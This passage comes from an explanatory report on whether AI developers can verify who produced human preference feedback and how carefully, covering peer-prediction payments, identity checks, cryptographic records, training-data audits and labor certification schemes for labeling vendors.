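Many annotators also write in a second language and may ask a chatbot to polish their English. Karr and colleagues found that Pangram flagged 80% of recent abstracts after an AI model had rewritten them for style, and GPTZero flagged 49%. If the vendor bans all AI use, such flags are correct. But the judgments in a polished critique may be entirely the annotator's own, and the detector can't distinguish that critique from one whose judgments came from the chatbot.

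### Paying for truth without knowing it

Some economists and computer scientists have tried to design payments that make honesty the best strategy even when nobody knows the right answer. Nolan Miller, Paul Resnick and Richard Zeckhauser called this the peer-prediction method in *Eliciting Informative Feedback* (2005). It pays annotators according to how their answers relate to their peers' answers.

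Paying annotators simply for matching a peer would invite collusion. If 95% of answers are harmless, two annotators can match every time by marking everything harmless without reading anything. In *Crowdsourced Judgement Elicitation with Endogenous Proficiency* (2013), Anirban Dasgupta and Arpita Ghosh proposed paying annotators based on how often they match on the same items minus how often they match on unrelated items. Annotators who mark everything harmless match 100% of the time on both, so they earn nothing.

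With preference comparisons in random order, two careful annotators match on 75% of shared items and 50% of unrelated ones, so they score the difference, 25 points, while a random clicker scores zero. But two people who use the same chatbot match on 100% of shared items and 50% of unrelated ones, so they score 50 points, twice the careful pair's score. Two people who always pick the longer answer also score 50. The proof that honesty earns the highest score assumes that annotators learn nothing about an item unless they make the effort to judge it, but anyone can see at a glance which answer is longer.

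The rule can also penalize honest answers. An annotator whose honest views match their peers' only 40% of the time would score −10 points by telling the truth and +10 by always reporting the opposite of what they think.

The original method's guarantee also relies on the assumption that all participants start with the same beliefs about how others will answer. *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision* (2026) calls this assumption unrealistic and proves that the guarantee can hold without it if the pool of participants is large and diverse enough. However, that paper applies the method to AI models rather than annotators, and annotators who secretly rely on the same chatbot are much less diverse than they look. *TRUST* (Huang, Tan and colleagues, 2026) proposes a voting system, for uses including data annotation, in which honest auditors profit and malicious ones lose money. It proves that the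 system reaches correct results even if up to 30% of participants are malicious, but it isn't clear what a correct result would be on a question of values.

Liu and colleagues studied a more ordinary arrangement, in which the buyer pays a bonus based on back-checks or repeated items. The buyer might pay a fixed bonus to everyone who scores above a threshold, or raise pay in proportion to the measured score. Both schemes do worse than if the buyer could see quality directly, but the gap shrinks faster under proportional pay as the buyer checks more items. Quadrupling the number of checks reduces the gap to about a quarter of its size under proportional pay, but only to a little under half under a fixed bonus. This result comes from a mathematical model that assumes rational annotators, so a buyer should test it before relying on it.

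### When careful people disagree

On value questions, even experts may give the buyer no standard to check against. Jafari, Rust and colleagues (2026), in *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback*, asked three certified psychiatrists to rate 360 AI answers to invented messages about mental health problems, using the same guide to score eight aspects of each answer. Their reliability ranged from 0.09 to 0.30, on a scale where 1 is perfect and researchers usually want at least 0.40. On one aspect, a statistic similar to kappa was −0.20, which means they agreed less than chance would predict. They disagreed most about suicide and self-harm.

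If a vendor had employed one of these psychiatrists and the buyer had put the other two on its panel, the back-check would probably have failed a qualified and careful person. Some of the psychiatrists consistently gave higher scores than others, by up to 1.69 points on a five-point scale, so random error doesn't explain the pattern. In interviews they described different approaches to treatment, which emphasized immediate safety, keeping the person engaged, or cultural context. These explanations fit the ratings, although explanations after the fact are weak evidence, since Wu's participants readily justified choices they had never made. The study shows that such disagreement can happen, but it had too few raters, only three, to show how common it is.

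Disagreement can also come from forcing people to name a single winner. In *Hidden Consensus*, Chua, Lee and colleagues (2026) let 20 Malaysians accept or reject each of three AI answers to questions about local life. Three people judged each question. For 85 of the 107 questions (79%), more than one answer was acceptable to at least two of the three people. For example, someone could reasonably date the country's independence to 1957, when Malaya became independent, or to 1963, when Malaysia was formed. In a preference comparison, an annotator who picked the less popular of two acceptable answers would look mistaken.

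The 79% figure is weaker evidence than it seems. Participants accepted 65% of the answers they saw. If they had accepted each answer at random at that rate, about 80% of the questions would have had more than one answer with majority support. The participants' written reasons are better evidence that they were making real judgments. A buyer who saw only the ratings couldn't tell broad-minded annotators from people who weren't reading.

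Buyers can partly separate careless labels from unusual opinions by checking whether each annotator's choices are logically consistent. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) removes logically inconsistent labels as errors but keeps differences of judgment as real information. Someone who prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A has made a mistake whatever their values are. A person clicking at random does this on a quarter of such triples, while an honest annotator with unusual views should rarely do it. An annotator who often disagrees with others but is self-consistent therefore probably holds a minority view, while one who is also inconsistent is probably careless. Neither check catches annotators who use a chatbot, because its choices are consistent and match those of most other annotators.

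For value questions, a buyer can learn more by comparing groups than by grading individuals. If a vendor's annotators in Malaysia split 44 to 56 on questions where a careful Malaysian panel splits 55 to 45, then going by the table above, about 130 comparisons would be enough to detect the difference, and the buyer wouldn't have to call any single answer wrong. But the panel has to resemble the vendor's annotators in the traits that shape their values, such as region, religion or profession. Otherwise, the gap may only reflect the different makeup of the two groups. To choose such a panel, the buyer has to know who the annotators really are.

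## Can anyone prove who gave the feedback and that it reached the model unaltered?

To verify its feedback, a developer has to establish that the person using each annotator account is the one who registered it, and that the stored record shows what that person chose. The developer can check for itself whether its model learned from that record, but a vendor, an auditor or a regulator would have to take its word. Each of these steps needs separate evidence, because even a record that nobody can alter may contain the choices of someone other than the registered annotator.

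### From a person to an account

Platforms usually start by asking annotators for an identity document. The annotator photographs a passport or driver's license and takes a selfie, and software checks whether the faces match. Many systems also require a short video, so that nobody can use a printed photograph instead. Under Scale AI's *Privacy Policy* (2025), which covers Outlier and Remotasks, the company and a verification firm called Persona may run such checks when someone signs up and "at regular intervals thereafter".

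A location check compares the annotator's internet address with the country on the account. An annotator elsewhere can defeat it by connecting through a proxy in an ordinary household in that country, and such proxies are easy to get. One advertisement quoted by AlgorithmWatch offered them with ready-made accounts and free training.

A face check shows who was in front of a camera at one moment. Victor, the Kenyan who said he worked on a Canadian's account, split the earnings with its owner, so the owner had a reason to help him pass. If the platform sends the request to the owner's phone, the owner can take the selfie in Canada while Victor keeps working. Requiring a selfie from the camera on the computer used for the task is better, but Victor could be operating that computer remotely.

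Unannounced checks work better against people who share an account only occasionally. Suppose a nurse lets a sibling do a fifth of the work, and the platform asks for a selfie once a day at a random moment. Over five working days, the platform has a 67% chance of catching the sibling (1 − 0.8⁵), compared with 20% if it checks once a week.

Platforms can also monitor annotators as they work. *The people training AI say they're being surveilled*, from the newsletter Popular AI (2026), describes an August 2026 notice under which Outlier captures annotators' screens about once a minute on some projects and sometimes records video. The captures can reveal a chatbot in another browser tab but not one on a phone, and because the tool doesn't use the webcam, they don't show who is at the keyboard.

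Outlier deletes ordinary captures after seven days unless it selects them for an investigation, and it can keep video for 90 days. An auditor who arrived a month after a project ended would find almost no captures, so auditors would have to take a sample during the project.

Automated detection can lead to a suspended account or withheld pay, in severe cases after a single capture. A 40-hour week produces about 2,400 captures per annotator. If the software misread one in 100,000, about 24 of every 1,000 honest annotators would be falsely flagged each week. A person should review the capture before anyone loses pay over it.

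### What the checks cost annotators

On October 27, 2026, noyb, a privacy group in Vienna, filed five complaints against Scale AI, two in Austria and one each in France, Italy and the Netherlands. noyb's announcement, *AI training platform Outlier illegally surveils European platform workers*, says that Outlier collects huge amounts of personal data and forces annotators to go through "invasive biometric verification" to earn money. The group argues that this violates the GDPR, the European Union's data protection law.

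Rijo (2026), in *Scale AI faces 5 GDPR complaints over tracking of Outlier AI trainers*, groups the complaints under three grievances: trackers on annotators' devices, repeated face checks, and requests for personal data that Scale allegedly never answered. Each complaint was filed on behalf of one annotator. Because Scale has no main office in the EU, no single regulator takes the lead, and the four authorities could reach different conclusions.

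The tracking allegations are the most detailed. EconoTimes' *noyb Files Five EU Privacy Complaints Over Scale AI's Outlier Platform* (2026) reports that a Dutch annotator recorded a computer connecting to trackers associated with LinkedIn, Google and several analytics firms during work on May 22. The French complaint alleges that one of those firms, Fullstory, logged cursor movements and keyboard input. Rijo quotes Lisa Steinfeld Leiser, a lawyer at noyb, asking, "Why should LinkedIn or Facebook know which tasks you're working on?"

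Scale called the allegations "unfounded and inaccurate" in a statement to Reuters that EconoTimes quotes. The company said it discloses its practices, requires annotators' consent for them, and uses the tools to verify identity, prevent fraud, protect clients' confidential projects and pay people accurately. A spokesperson said annotators switch on the screen recorder themselves. No regulator has ruled on the allegations.

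The appeal to consent doesn't quite fit Scale's own screen-monitoring notice. As Popular AI points out, Scale states there that it relies on "legitimate interests" under the GDPR, not consent. This legal basis requires weighing the company's needs against the annotator's rights. Annotators may refuse the recording, but then they can't do paid work on the projects that require it.

Only some of the data covered by the complaints would help an auditor. A TikTok or LinkedIn tracker doesn't show who compared two answers, so regulators could ban it without making provenance harder to verify. Keyboard logs, however, can help show who used a chatbot, and repeated face checks are among the few defenses against rented accounts. A ruling against them would protect European annotators' privacy but leave developers less sure who those annotators were.

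Vendors could probably get much of the same assurance with less data. An independent firm could check each annotator's identity and issue a permanent code, and the developer would see only the code and the dates of successful checks. An auditor could then ask the firm for the identity records behind a small random sample of codes. Scale AI's policy instead allows it to give customers an annotator's name, location and qualifications to show that it has confirmed the person's identity. The policy also allows the company to keep face measurements for up to two years after the annotator's last contact with the platform.

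### From an account to a stored record

When an annotator makes a choice, such as an engineer on a project like Marlin preferring one piece of code over another, ordinary cryptography can show whether anyone changed it later.

1. The platform writes a record containing both pieces of code, the guidelines in force, the account, the start and finish times, and the choice. It adds a long random number.
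2. It runs the record through a hash function, which turns a file of any size into a short string of characters. The same file always gives the same string, and the slightest change gives a completely different one. With the common function SHA-256, the hash of the letter A begins 559aead0 and that of the letter B begins df7e70e5.
3. The engineer's computer signs the hash with a private key. Anyone with the matching public key can confirm that the signature came from that private key.
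4. The platform sends the hash to the developer and to an outside time-stamping service, which signs it again together with the date and time. Neither of them needs to see the record.
5. Months later, an auditor asks for the record, hashes it and compares the result with the string the developer received. If someone has changed B to A, the two won't match.

Sending the hash commits the vendor to one version of the record without revealing it. The random number keeps the choice secret. Without it, anyone who knew the rest of the record could compute the hash with A and with B and see which one matched.

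A vendor can send a single hash to cover a million comparisons. It hashes each comparison, combines the hashes in pairs, hashes each pair, and repeats until one hash is left. This structure is called a Merkle tree. The developer stores the final hash. To prove later that a particular comparison was in the batch, the vendor supplies the record and about 20 other hashes.

A reviewer can still correct an engineer's mistake by adding a second record that includes the hash of the first. The first record stays unchanged, so an auditor can see both choices and who made each. Consecutive numbering would expose missing records. A time stamp proves only that a record existed by a certain time, so a dishonest vendor could have prepared it weeks before. The developer can rule that out by publishing a new random number every morning and requiring it in that day's records.

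These measures would have made deception harder for the Indian manufacturer that kept two sets of time records. If it had sent its buyers a hash of its time records every evening, it would have had to invent the false hours the same day, before it knew when an auditor would come or what the auditor would ask. A labeling vendor under the same rule couldn't change its logs undetected after hearing about an audit.

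The record could still be false from the start. If Victor chooses B on the Canadian account, the record will permanently show that a Canadian chose B. If the platform's software generates choices with a chatbot and signs them with annotators' keys, every hash will still match. A signature shows only which key was used, and whoever controls the account may also control the key.

Annotators could help by keeping a signed receipt for each choice. Their memories would be a poor substitute, as Wu's experiment with switched choices showed. Receipts would also give annotators evidence of their own in a dispute over pay. At present, some can't see what data a platform holds about them. According to Popular AI, noyb says four annotators asked Scale for their data and got no answer.

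The Scale AI project files that outsiders could edit in 2025 show what can go wrong without such controls. If an outsider had changed a rule in an instruction manual, annotators might have followed the new rule in good faith and produced comparisons that broke the client's instructions, even though every account and choice was genuine. An outsider could also have edited a list of suspected cheats so that a careful annotator lost their job or a banned one got back in. Nobody has reported that either happened.

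If every comparison's record had included a hash of the manual, an auditor could have established which version each annotator saw. Scale would still have needed to limit who could open the files, because the hash wouldn't have prevented the edit or kept the manuals confidential. Limiting access is much simpler than any of the cryptography.

### From a stored record to a trained model

Even if a vendor delivers perfect records, the developer could discard them, relabel them or give them almost no weight. The developer's training logs are the most direct evidence of what happened, but the developer can edit those logs. Researchers have therefore looked for ways to prove which data produced a model.

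One approach is to repeat part of the training. In *Proof-of-Learning* (2021), Hengrui Jia and colleagues proposed that a developer save copies of the model at intervals, along with the data used between copies. An auditor picks some of these intervals, reruns the training and checks that the result nearly matches the copy saved at the end of each. Small differences are allowed because the same calculation can give slightly different results on different chips.

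Dami Choi, Yonadav Shavit and David Duvenaud added further checks in *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (2023). The developer commits in advance to the random order of the data, so it can't choose a convenient order afterwards. A model also briefly memorizes the data it has just been trained on, so the auditor checks whether a saved copy predicts the most recent data unusually well. If it doesn't, the developer may not have used that data.

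Spot checks can miss a small change. Suppose a developer saves a training run as 1,000 segments and uses altered comparisons in ten of them. An auditor who reruns 50 segments at random has about a 40% chance of picking at least one of the ten. To have a 97% chance, the auditor would need to rerun 300, almost a third of the training.

A reward model's training is usually short, so an auditor might be able to check it by rerunning all of it from the vendor's comparisons. But the main model isn't trained directly on those comparisons, so the auditor would also have to verify that this reward model alone scored the main model's answers throughout reinforcement learning.

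In principle, a developer could prove all this without showing anyone its data or its model by using a zero-knowledge proof, a cryptographic proof that someone performed a calculation correctly, which reveals nothing else about the inputs. Huang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing Data Provenance in LLM Fine-tuning via Intrinsic Distributional Fingerprints*, say the method takes a prohibitive amount of computation and needs the trainer's cooperation. A vendor that suspects a developer of misusing its data can't count on that cooperation.

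Without cooperation, an auditor can only test the finished model. The usual test, membership inference, checks whether a particular text is unusually predictable to the model, which suggests the model was trained on it. Huang and colleagues trained a 4-billion-parameter model on 7,000 real conversations between patients and doctors, then ran a standard version of the test in which low scores are supposed to indicate training data. The real conversations scored higher than unrelated synthetic ones in every variant they tried. When the trainer had paraphrased the data first, the scores were 0.411 and 0.115 respectively, so the test would have wrongly indicated that the trainer had not used the real conversations.

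Their own method compares the wording and meaning of a model's answers with those of the dataset as a whole. It outperformed the existing tests on medical and legal text, even after paraphrasing, because characteristic words such as "ChatDoctor" still appeared in the model's output. This might help a vendor that sells example answers, but it wouldn't help with preference comparisons, where the annotator only chooses between two texts that models wrote.

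### Marks that survive training

Feedback may leave a trace in a model's behavior. In *Behavioral Canaries*, Chen, Yuan and Kairouz (2026) used this to test whether a developer trains on users' uploaded documents after promising not to. The auditor plants a rare marker in some documents and, whenever the marker is present, gives feedback that favors responses with an odd feature, such as a short row of emojis. If the developer trains on the documents and the feedback together, the model should become slightly more likely to produce that feature when a new document contains the marker.

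For each of two tasks, Chen and colleagues trained 100 models, half with the documents and half without. They set the detection threshold to wrongly flag 10% of the compliant models. At that threshold, the test detected 67% of the violating models on question answering and 60% on meeting summaries. With so few models these rates are rough, and the first could plausibly be as low as 33% or as high as 77%.

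An alarm on the question-answering task would be right 87% of the time if half of all developers broke the promise, but about 43% of the time if only one in ten did. At these error rates, an alarm would justify asking for training records but not accusing the developer.

The test also assumes favorable conditions. Marked items have to make up 1% of the data that remains after the developer's filtering, or about 310 of the roughly 31,000 items used to train InstructGPT. The auditor needs the probabilities the model gives to individual words, which not every developer reveals. The feedback came from an automatic rule rather than from annotators.

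Chen and colleagues also didn't measure how well an auditor could tell whether a developer had used a labeling vendor's batch of feedback at all, because all the models in their experiment trained on the feedback. The models differed in whether training included the documents.

Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Radioactive Feedback*, came closer to that question, though with an AI judge instead of annotators. The judge scores another model's answers and adjusts each score slightly according to a secret list of habits. For example, it might add 5% of the scale to a good answer that solves a programming problem from the top down and subtract 5% from one that works from the bottom up. A model trained on the adjusted scores picks up these habits. The judge's owner then gives the model new problems and checks whether its correct answers follow the secret list more often than those of models that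 weren't trained on the adjusted scores.

All eight models trained on marked scores set off the alarm, and none of 40 others did. These results are good, but the samples are so small that the true detection rate could plausibly be as low as about 69%, and the false alarm rate as high as about 7%.

The experiment also showed the effect of a small shared bias. When the judge favored a single habit, the trained models' use of it rose by between 6 and 65 percentage points, while their ability to solve problems barely changed. A developer that checked only whether the answers were correct would have missed the rise.

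The judge in this experiment marked its scores throughout training, and the problems were in code and mathematics, where a computer can check the answers. Human comparisons would be only one signal among several. To mark them, a vendor would have to ask annotators to favor some harmless habit, or quietly reverse some of their closest choices. Either method would corrupt the feedback to make it traceable, and a developer that found out might reasonably call it sabotage. But if the developer agreed to the marks in advance, it would know what to remove.

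Li and colleagues mention an earlier method, PreferCare (2025), that marks a fixed set of preferences, which is closer to what vendors sell, and tests whether someone trained a model on that set. Nobody appears to have tried any of these methods on human comparisons used to train a full-scale commercial model. Even a successful test would show only that the marked items had an effect, and the developer could still have altered the rest of the batch.

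### What documentation standards cover

Many organizations already document their datasets in a standard form. The best-known form, from *Datasheets for Datasets* (Gebru et al., 2018), is a list of questions about why someone created a dataset, who collected it, how they were paid and how the data was cleaned. The Data & Trust Alliance, a business group, has a shorter set of standard fields, such as a dataset's source, dates and method of production. C2PA, a standard for images, video and other media, attaches a signed history to a file. *Attestation across the AI Supply Chain* (Vincent, 2026) proposes linking efforts like these through verifiable records of "who contributed what, in what role, to which model or output".

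| Standard or proposal | Who did the work | Whether the record changed | Which model used it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Datasheets | Describes the workforce as a group | Describes the processing, without proof | Lists uses the author knows of |
| Data & Trust Alliance fields | Identifies the dataset's issuer | Gives dates and methods, without proof | Not covered |
| C2PA | Identifies the holder of a signing key | Reveals later changes | Not covered |
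| Vincent's proposed records | Would cover each contributor | Would cover validation | Would cover the model |

A datasheet is the easiest of these to produce and to falsify, because the vendor fills it in. It is still useful, because if a vendor states in writing that registered nurses made every comparison, an auditor can check that claim and a buyer has grounds to sue if it is false. But a datasheet describes the whole dataset, so it can be accurate on average and wrong about the most important items.

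C2PA's signed history works much like the signed record of the engineer's choice. It has the same weakness at the start of the record, because the signature often belongs to a company or a piece of software and so doesn't identify the person at the keyboard.

The records Vincent proposes would cover the most, but they don't exist yet. Someone would have to design the format, decide who counts as a verifier and persuade developers to name the models. Vincent accepts that this would raise the cost of training data and evaluation.

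Vincent gives the example of ChatGPT Health. When OpenAI introduced it, the company cited 260 physicians who had given feedback on the model's answers more than 600,000 times, or about 2,300 times each. In a separate calculation, Vincent assumes that a careful review takes half an hour per answer. At that rate, each physician would have needed about 29 weeks of full-time work, so most of the feedback was probably much quicker, perhaps a choice between two answers or a score on one point. Customers can't tell from the announcement, but an auditor could find out from a record of who judged each answer and for how long.

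## Do existing schemes for auditing labeling vendors check the feedback?

Existing schemes give an auditor little help in finding out who judged an answer and how carefully. In the most thorough one, researchers interview annotators about their pay and treatment but don't examine the annotators' judgments. Another is a list of questions for developers to ask their vendors. International standards cover the quality and provenance of data, but companies can meet them with procedures they largely design themselves.

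### How Fairwork evaluates a vendor

The interviews come from Fairwork, a nonprofit that grew out of research at the University of Oxford and the Berlin Social Science Center. Its *AI Supply Chain Evaluation* (2026) sets out five principles for AI work: fair pay, conditions, contracts, management and representation. A vendor can earn up to two points for each. For pay, it gets one point if everyone earns at least the minimum wage for all hours worked, and a second if everyone also earns a living wage.

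That evaluation covered Tinkogroup, a labeling company registered in Estonia with about 55 workers, mostly in Ukraine. Fairwork's researchers read public documents, met managers, and collected policies and contracts. The company forwarded an invitation to a confidential survey, which 23 workers answered, and the researchers interviewed eight of them. They paid each worker about $12 for the survey and $18 for the interview. They then showed Tinkogroup a provisional scorecard with suggested changes and accepted more evidence before finalizing the result. They published their findings but not the score.

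The German development ministry funded the project and Tinkogroup paid nothing, so the company couldn't reward a lenient report with more business. The interviews were also better protected than those in most social audits, although managers knew who had been invited.

Nobody compared a label with a second opinion. Fairwork's principles do not require labels to be accurate, annotators to follow the right guidelines, or the registered person to do the work. To earn both points for contracts, a vendor must monitor working conditions at any subcontractor. This could help with provenance, because the vendor would have to know who its subcontractors were. At Tinkogroup, though, the assurance that it had no subcontractors came from managers.

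The evaluations can also leave out the workers whose identity is hardest to check. Fairwork (2025) gave the vendor Appen 4 points out of 10 after studying one site in the Philippines with about 1,400 data workers. Appen claims a "global crowd" of over a million, many of them remote freelancers, so the evaluation covered less than 0.2% of that number. Anyone renting an account would almost certainly be among the freelancers. Fairwork rates online platforms separately, including Remotasks, but again on how they treat workers. The Global Recruiter's *Cloudwork fails to meet standards* reports that most of the 16 platforms in the 2025 ratings failed even basic standards.

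### What the rated vendors changed

Sama, an annotation company with offices in Kenya and Uganda, has the longest record with Fairwork. It invited Fairwork's researchers in 2023 and at first earned no points. Workers described bullying and a "culture of fear". Sama then committed to 24 changes, and its score rose to 5. When Fairwork (2025) evaluated Sama again, the score fell to 3, and the researchers couldn't confirm seven of the 24 changes.

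The lower score doesn't prove that conditions got worse. In 2023, Fairwork gave points partly for promises, but in 2025 it counted only policies and practices that were in place. Sama also refused to let the researchers visit its sites or survey the whole company, so they found 32 current and recent workers through unions, other contacts and a public call on social media. This let workers talk without Sama's knowledge, but people with complaints were probably more likely to come forward. Fairwork says that its samples aren't representative and that a missing point may only mean it didn't have enough evidence to award one.

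Even the stricter score rested partly on documents. Workers said that Sama sometimes didn't pay them for meetings or for correcting their own tasks. Sama rewrote its overtime policy to count this as working time and told its staff. Fairwork accepted that as enough for the minimum-wage point, but it doesn't show that anyone has since received the money. Most of Tinkogroup's 15 changes were also new policies or contract wording. One removed a 10% limit on yearly raises, but none directly raised anyone's pay.

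Among the more concrete changes, Sama raised its lowest monthly salary in Kenya by about 2%, to 30,805 shillings ($238). Appen gave content moderators ten extra days of paid leave and set up a monthly forum where workers can raise concerns.

A few of the changes could affect the feedback directly. For example, Fairwork credits Appen with clarifying how workers can appeal quality audits that lower their performance scores. If a reviewer marks a correct judgment as wrong, the annotator can now appeal, and the vendor can correct both the score and the data.

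Sama also introduced software that sets daily targets from the team's average output. Fairwork describes this as a protection against excessive workloads, but it could have the opposite effect. If everyone on a team carefully finishes 40 items a day, and then half of them start skimming and finish 60, the average rises to 50 and the careful half misses the target. Whether this happened at Sama depends on how it checked quality before counting an item as finished.

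A vendor can also earn a better labor score by not collecting evidence that a provenance auditor would want. Screen captures, for example, are one of the few ways to see that a remote annotator has a chatbot open. Under Fairwork's principles, vendors should avoid excessive surveillance and collect as little data about workers as possible. Sama stopped using invasive screen monitoring in 2023, and Appen stopped using the tracking program Time Doctor in March 2025.

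But monitoring can also make the records less accurate. Some Appen projects measure "tool time", which stops counting after two minutes of inactivity. One worker, under the pseudonym Marites, told Fairwork that annotators ask colleagues to "hit our mouse" so they can go to the toilet. The vendor's log then counts them as working while they are away. An auditor who relied on that log to establish who was at the keyboard, or how long a judgment took, would be misled.

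### What happened to Sama

In the same year that Fairwork lowered Sama's score, the company renewed its certification as a B Corporation, a label for businesses that meet social and environmental standards. Sama (2025) announced that its B Corporation score had risen by 19.9 points. Both results could be right, since the announcement also covered matters such as electricity and carbon emissions. A developer that saw only the B Corporation label wouldn't have learned that workers were afraid to complain.

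In April 2026, Sama sent redundancy notices to 1,108 people in Nairobi after Meta ended a contract, according to Capital FM's *Sama to lay off 1,108 Nairobi staff after Meta contract exit* (2026). In November it was winding down and selling its assets. *Former Meta and OpenAI Contractor Sama Liquidates, Citing Lawsuits* (Perrigo, 2026) describes a letter to creditors that gave lawsuits as the reason.

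Vota (2026), in *IFC Checked Sama's Fire Exits. Nobody Checked the Client Exit*, criticizes the development organizations that promoted this kind of outsourcing for ignoring the risk of depending on one client. Fairwork's principles don't measure that risk either, though they call for severance pay and consultation when jobs are cut. The risk also matters for provenance, because a developer that leaves the records of who labeled its data with a vendor may have to get them from a liquidator if the vendor goes out of business, assuming the records still exist.

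### Certifying the buyer

Fairwork concluded from its ratings that public benchmarking alone doesn't get standards into companies' purchasing or hold anyone accountable over time (*Certification for the human labour behind AI*). Its newer certification therefore goes to the company that commissions the work, such as an AI developer, which can require its vendors to cooperate.

Fairwork first maps the suppliers, reads contracts and payroll records, and interviews workers. It then agrees on an improvement plan with the company, helps carry it out, and returns for a follow-up audit one to two years later. A company can earn the Onboard certificate, which is valid for 12 months, once it has accepted the findings and a binding plan. It earns the higher level, Endorsed, when Fairwork has verified the improvements.

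This design deals with some of the problems at Sama. Certification can't go ahead if a supplier denies access or obstructs contact with workers, and Fairwork can suspend or revoke a certificate. The applicant is also the buyer, which can threaten to take its business elsewhere. That threat made Gap's suppliers improve.

The arrangement has weaknesses familiar from factory audits. The applicant chooses Fairwork and pays it a fee based on the number of suppliers and the depth of the work. Fairwork is a nonprofit and says it has no commercial stake in the outcome, but it would still lose income if a client left. Audit reports stay confidential unless the company agrees to publish them. Fairwork's descriptions also differ on what a company can show after a confidential audit. *Building Fair AI Supply Chains* says a company that buys only the audit gets the Onboard certificate, while the certification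 page offers that certificate as part of the full process.

A certificate normally covers one project, so a developer could submit its best-run one. Fairwork can refuse a scope that is too narrow, and the mark has to show what it covers. A project like Marlin, in which software engineers compared code, might not qualify, because Fairwork includes data annotation but usually excludes "specialised technical engineering", and Marlin was arguably both.

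Fairwork's process is also slow. The stages it lists add up to 23 to 40 weeks before a decision. Some labeling projects close within weeks, so the annotators may have left before anyone interviews them. The scheme suits long-running work better.

The certification page lists no company that has earned either certificate. Its two case studies are about vendors that Fairwork rated, Sama and the Bulgarian company Humans in the Loop. Humans in the Loop put the researchers in touch with its subcontractors and their workers, which shows that Fairwork can follow a supply chain past the first supplier when a company cooperates.

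### Questions without an auditor

The Partnership on AI, a nonprofit whose members include large AI companies, took a lighter approach. In 2024 it published two drafts for comment. Its *Data Enrichment Vendor Engagement Guidance* lists questions for developers to ask a vendor when choosing it, negotiating the contract, running the project and reviewing the project afterwards. Most of the questions concern pay, complaints and well-being.

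Some of the questions would also help a developer judge quality. They cover how the vendor tests whether annotators understand a task, how often it checks their work, whether their expertise fits the task, and what might explain changes in quality. The developer also asks how many workers quit in the past year and how many the vendor removed for poor performance or misconduct. Few vendors publish the number removed, which would at least give an auditor a starting point.

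Partnership on AI's *Transparency Template* is for the developer's own use. Project teams record how they chose annotators, tested the instructions and let people contest rejected work. The company as a whole reports where its workers live and what percentage it hired directly, through a managed service or through a platform. Outsiders would learn much more about provenance from published answers than most developers now disclose, but they couldn't tell from company-wide percentages who made a particular comparison.

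No auditor checks the answers, and there is no passing score. If a vendor claimed to test every annotator's understanding, the developer would have to verify the claim itself. The guidance does prompt vendors and developers to agree on penalties, but mainly for failing to protect workers' well-being.

### What an ISO certificate covers

Vendors also cite standards from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO). ISO doesn't certify companies itself, so a vendor hires a separate certification body, which normally issues a certificate for three years and does a shorter audit each year. The auditors read documents, interview staff and follow a sample of the work to see whether the vendor does what its procedures require.

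ISO/IEC 42001, a standard for managing AI published in 2023, lists controls that include a documented process for recording the provenance of data, requirements for data quality, and oversight of suppliers. A company can leave out a control if it justifies the decision, and it chooses what the certificate covers. A vendor could therefore seek certification for the software its annotators use but not for how it recruits and checks them.

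The ISO/IEC 5259 series deals more specifically with the quality of data for machine learning, and one part covers how to organize labeling by people. The series includes quality measures such as accuracy and consistency, but companies choose the levels they need. A vendor might decide that two engineers should agree on 60% of comparisons, measure this every month and meet its target. The vendor would be following a sound process, but a buyer would still have to decide whether 60% was good enough.

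These standards come closest to what an audit of feedback would need, but an auditor can confirm that a vendor records an annotator's name for every item without finding out whether that person did the work.

| Question | Fairwork evaluation | Fairwork certification | Partnership on AI drafts | ISO/IEC 42001 certificate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who pays? | Public funds, for Tinkogroup | The applicant | No audit to pay for | The certified company |
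| Who chooses the auditor? | Fairwork uses its own researchers | The applicant, by choosing Fairwork | No auditor | The certified company |
| Do workers speak out of managers' sight? | Yes | Yes | Depends on the developer | Not required |
| Does it cover subcontractors? | In part | Yes, within the project | Asks about vendors and platforms | Requires oversight of suppliers |
| Does it look for borrowed accounts? | No | No | No | Not specifically |
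| Are results public? | Findings yes, score not always | Only if the company agrees | Only if the company publishes them | Certificate often, report rarely |
| What follows a failure? | A low score and suggestions | A plan, or loss of the certificate | Whatever the contract provides | Corrections, or loss of the certificate |
| Does it check quality or provenance? | No | No | Some questions, no checks | Checks procedures for both |

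### Would fairer conditions produce better feedback?

Fairwork and the Partnership on AI started with labor conditions because they thought the industry neglected them. Fairwork points to low wages, insecure contracts and the lack of any global standard for data work. The Partnership on AI found that developers and vendors tend to discuss cost and deadlines and overlook the workers. Starting with labor was sensible because developers already have a commercial reason to check the quality of what they buy. It is also easier to check whether workers are paid a minimum wage than whether their judgments are good.

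Both organizations add that treating annotators well improves the data. Fairwork writes that fair pay and secure jobs make for a more skilled and reliable workforce, which is "critical to long-term AI quality". Partnership on AI's *Protecting AI's Essential Workers* states that workers' well-being "directly impacts" the quality of AI systems. Runyon, in *Human layer of AI*, makes the same claim about stress and burnout. None of them gives any measurements. If the claim were right, a labor audit would be an indirect check on the feedback, so it is worth examining what has to be true:

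1. Ratings and certificates improve conditions in practice.
2. Better conditions make annotators stay longer, or leave them less tired and hurried.
3. Those annotators judge more carefully.
4. More careful judgments give the developer the feedback it asked for.

Some evidence suggests that ratings improve conditions. Sama's lowest salary went up, and workers at Appen now have a forum. But the improvements were often small or existed mainly in policy documents, and Fairwork had no comparison group of unrated vendors, which might have made some of the same changes.

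The evidence on how long annotators stay is harder to interpret. Vota describes a randomized trial by the economists David Atkin and Antoinette Schoar with 1,115 young people in Nairobi who had applied for Sama's training. Those who got training and a referral to a job at Sama later earned 37% more than the comparison group, while training alone made no difference. Sama paid about 2.5 times the formal minimum wage, and in 2020 its annotators stayed 25 months on average. The trial is good evidence that these jobs helped the people who got them, but it didn't test whether higher pay made annotators stay or examine the labels they produced.

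At Appen, nearly half the 129 workers who answered Fairwork's survey had worked there for three years or more. Yet 57% said they worried always or most of the time about covering their living costs. People may stay in a poor job because they can't find a better one. A survey of current workers also misses everyone who left quickly.

Suppose good conditions do keep annotators longer. If annotators need two months to learn a task, beginners make up 40% of the workforce when everyone stays five months and about 8% when everyone stays 25 months. If beginners match a careful panel 65% of the time and experienced annotators 75%, the longer stay raises overall agreement from 71% to about 74%. That gain would be worth having, but it assumes that annotators keep doing the same kind of task, and someone who has worked at a vendor for three years may have started using the current guidelines only this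 week.

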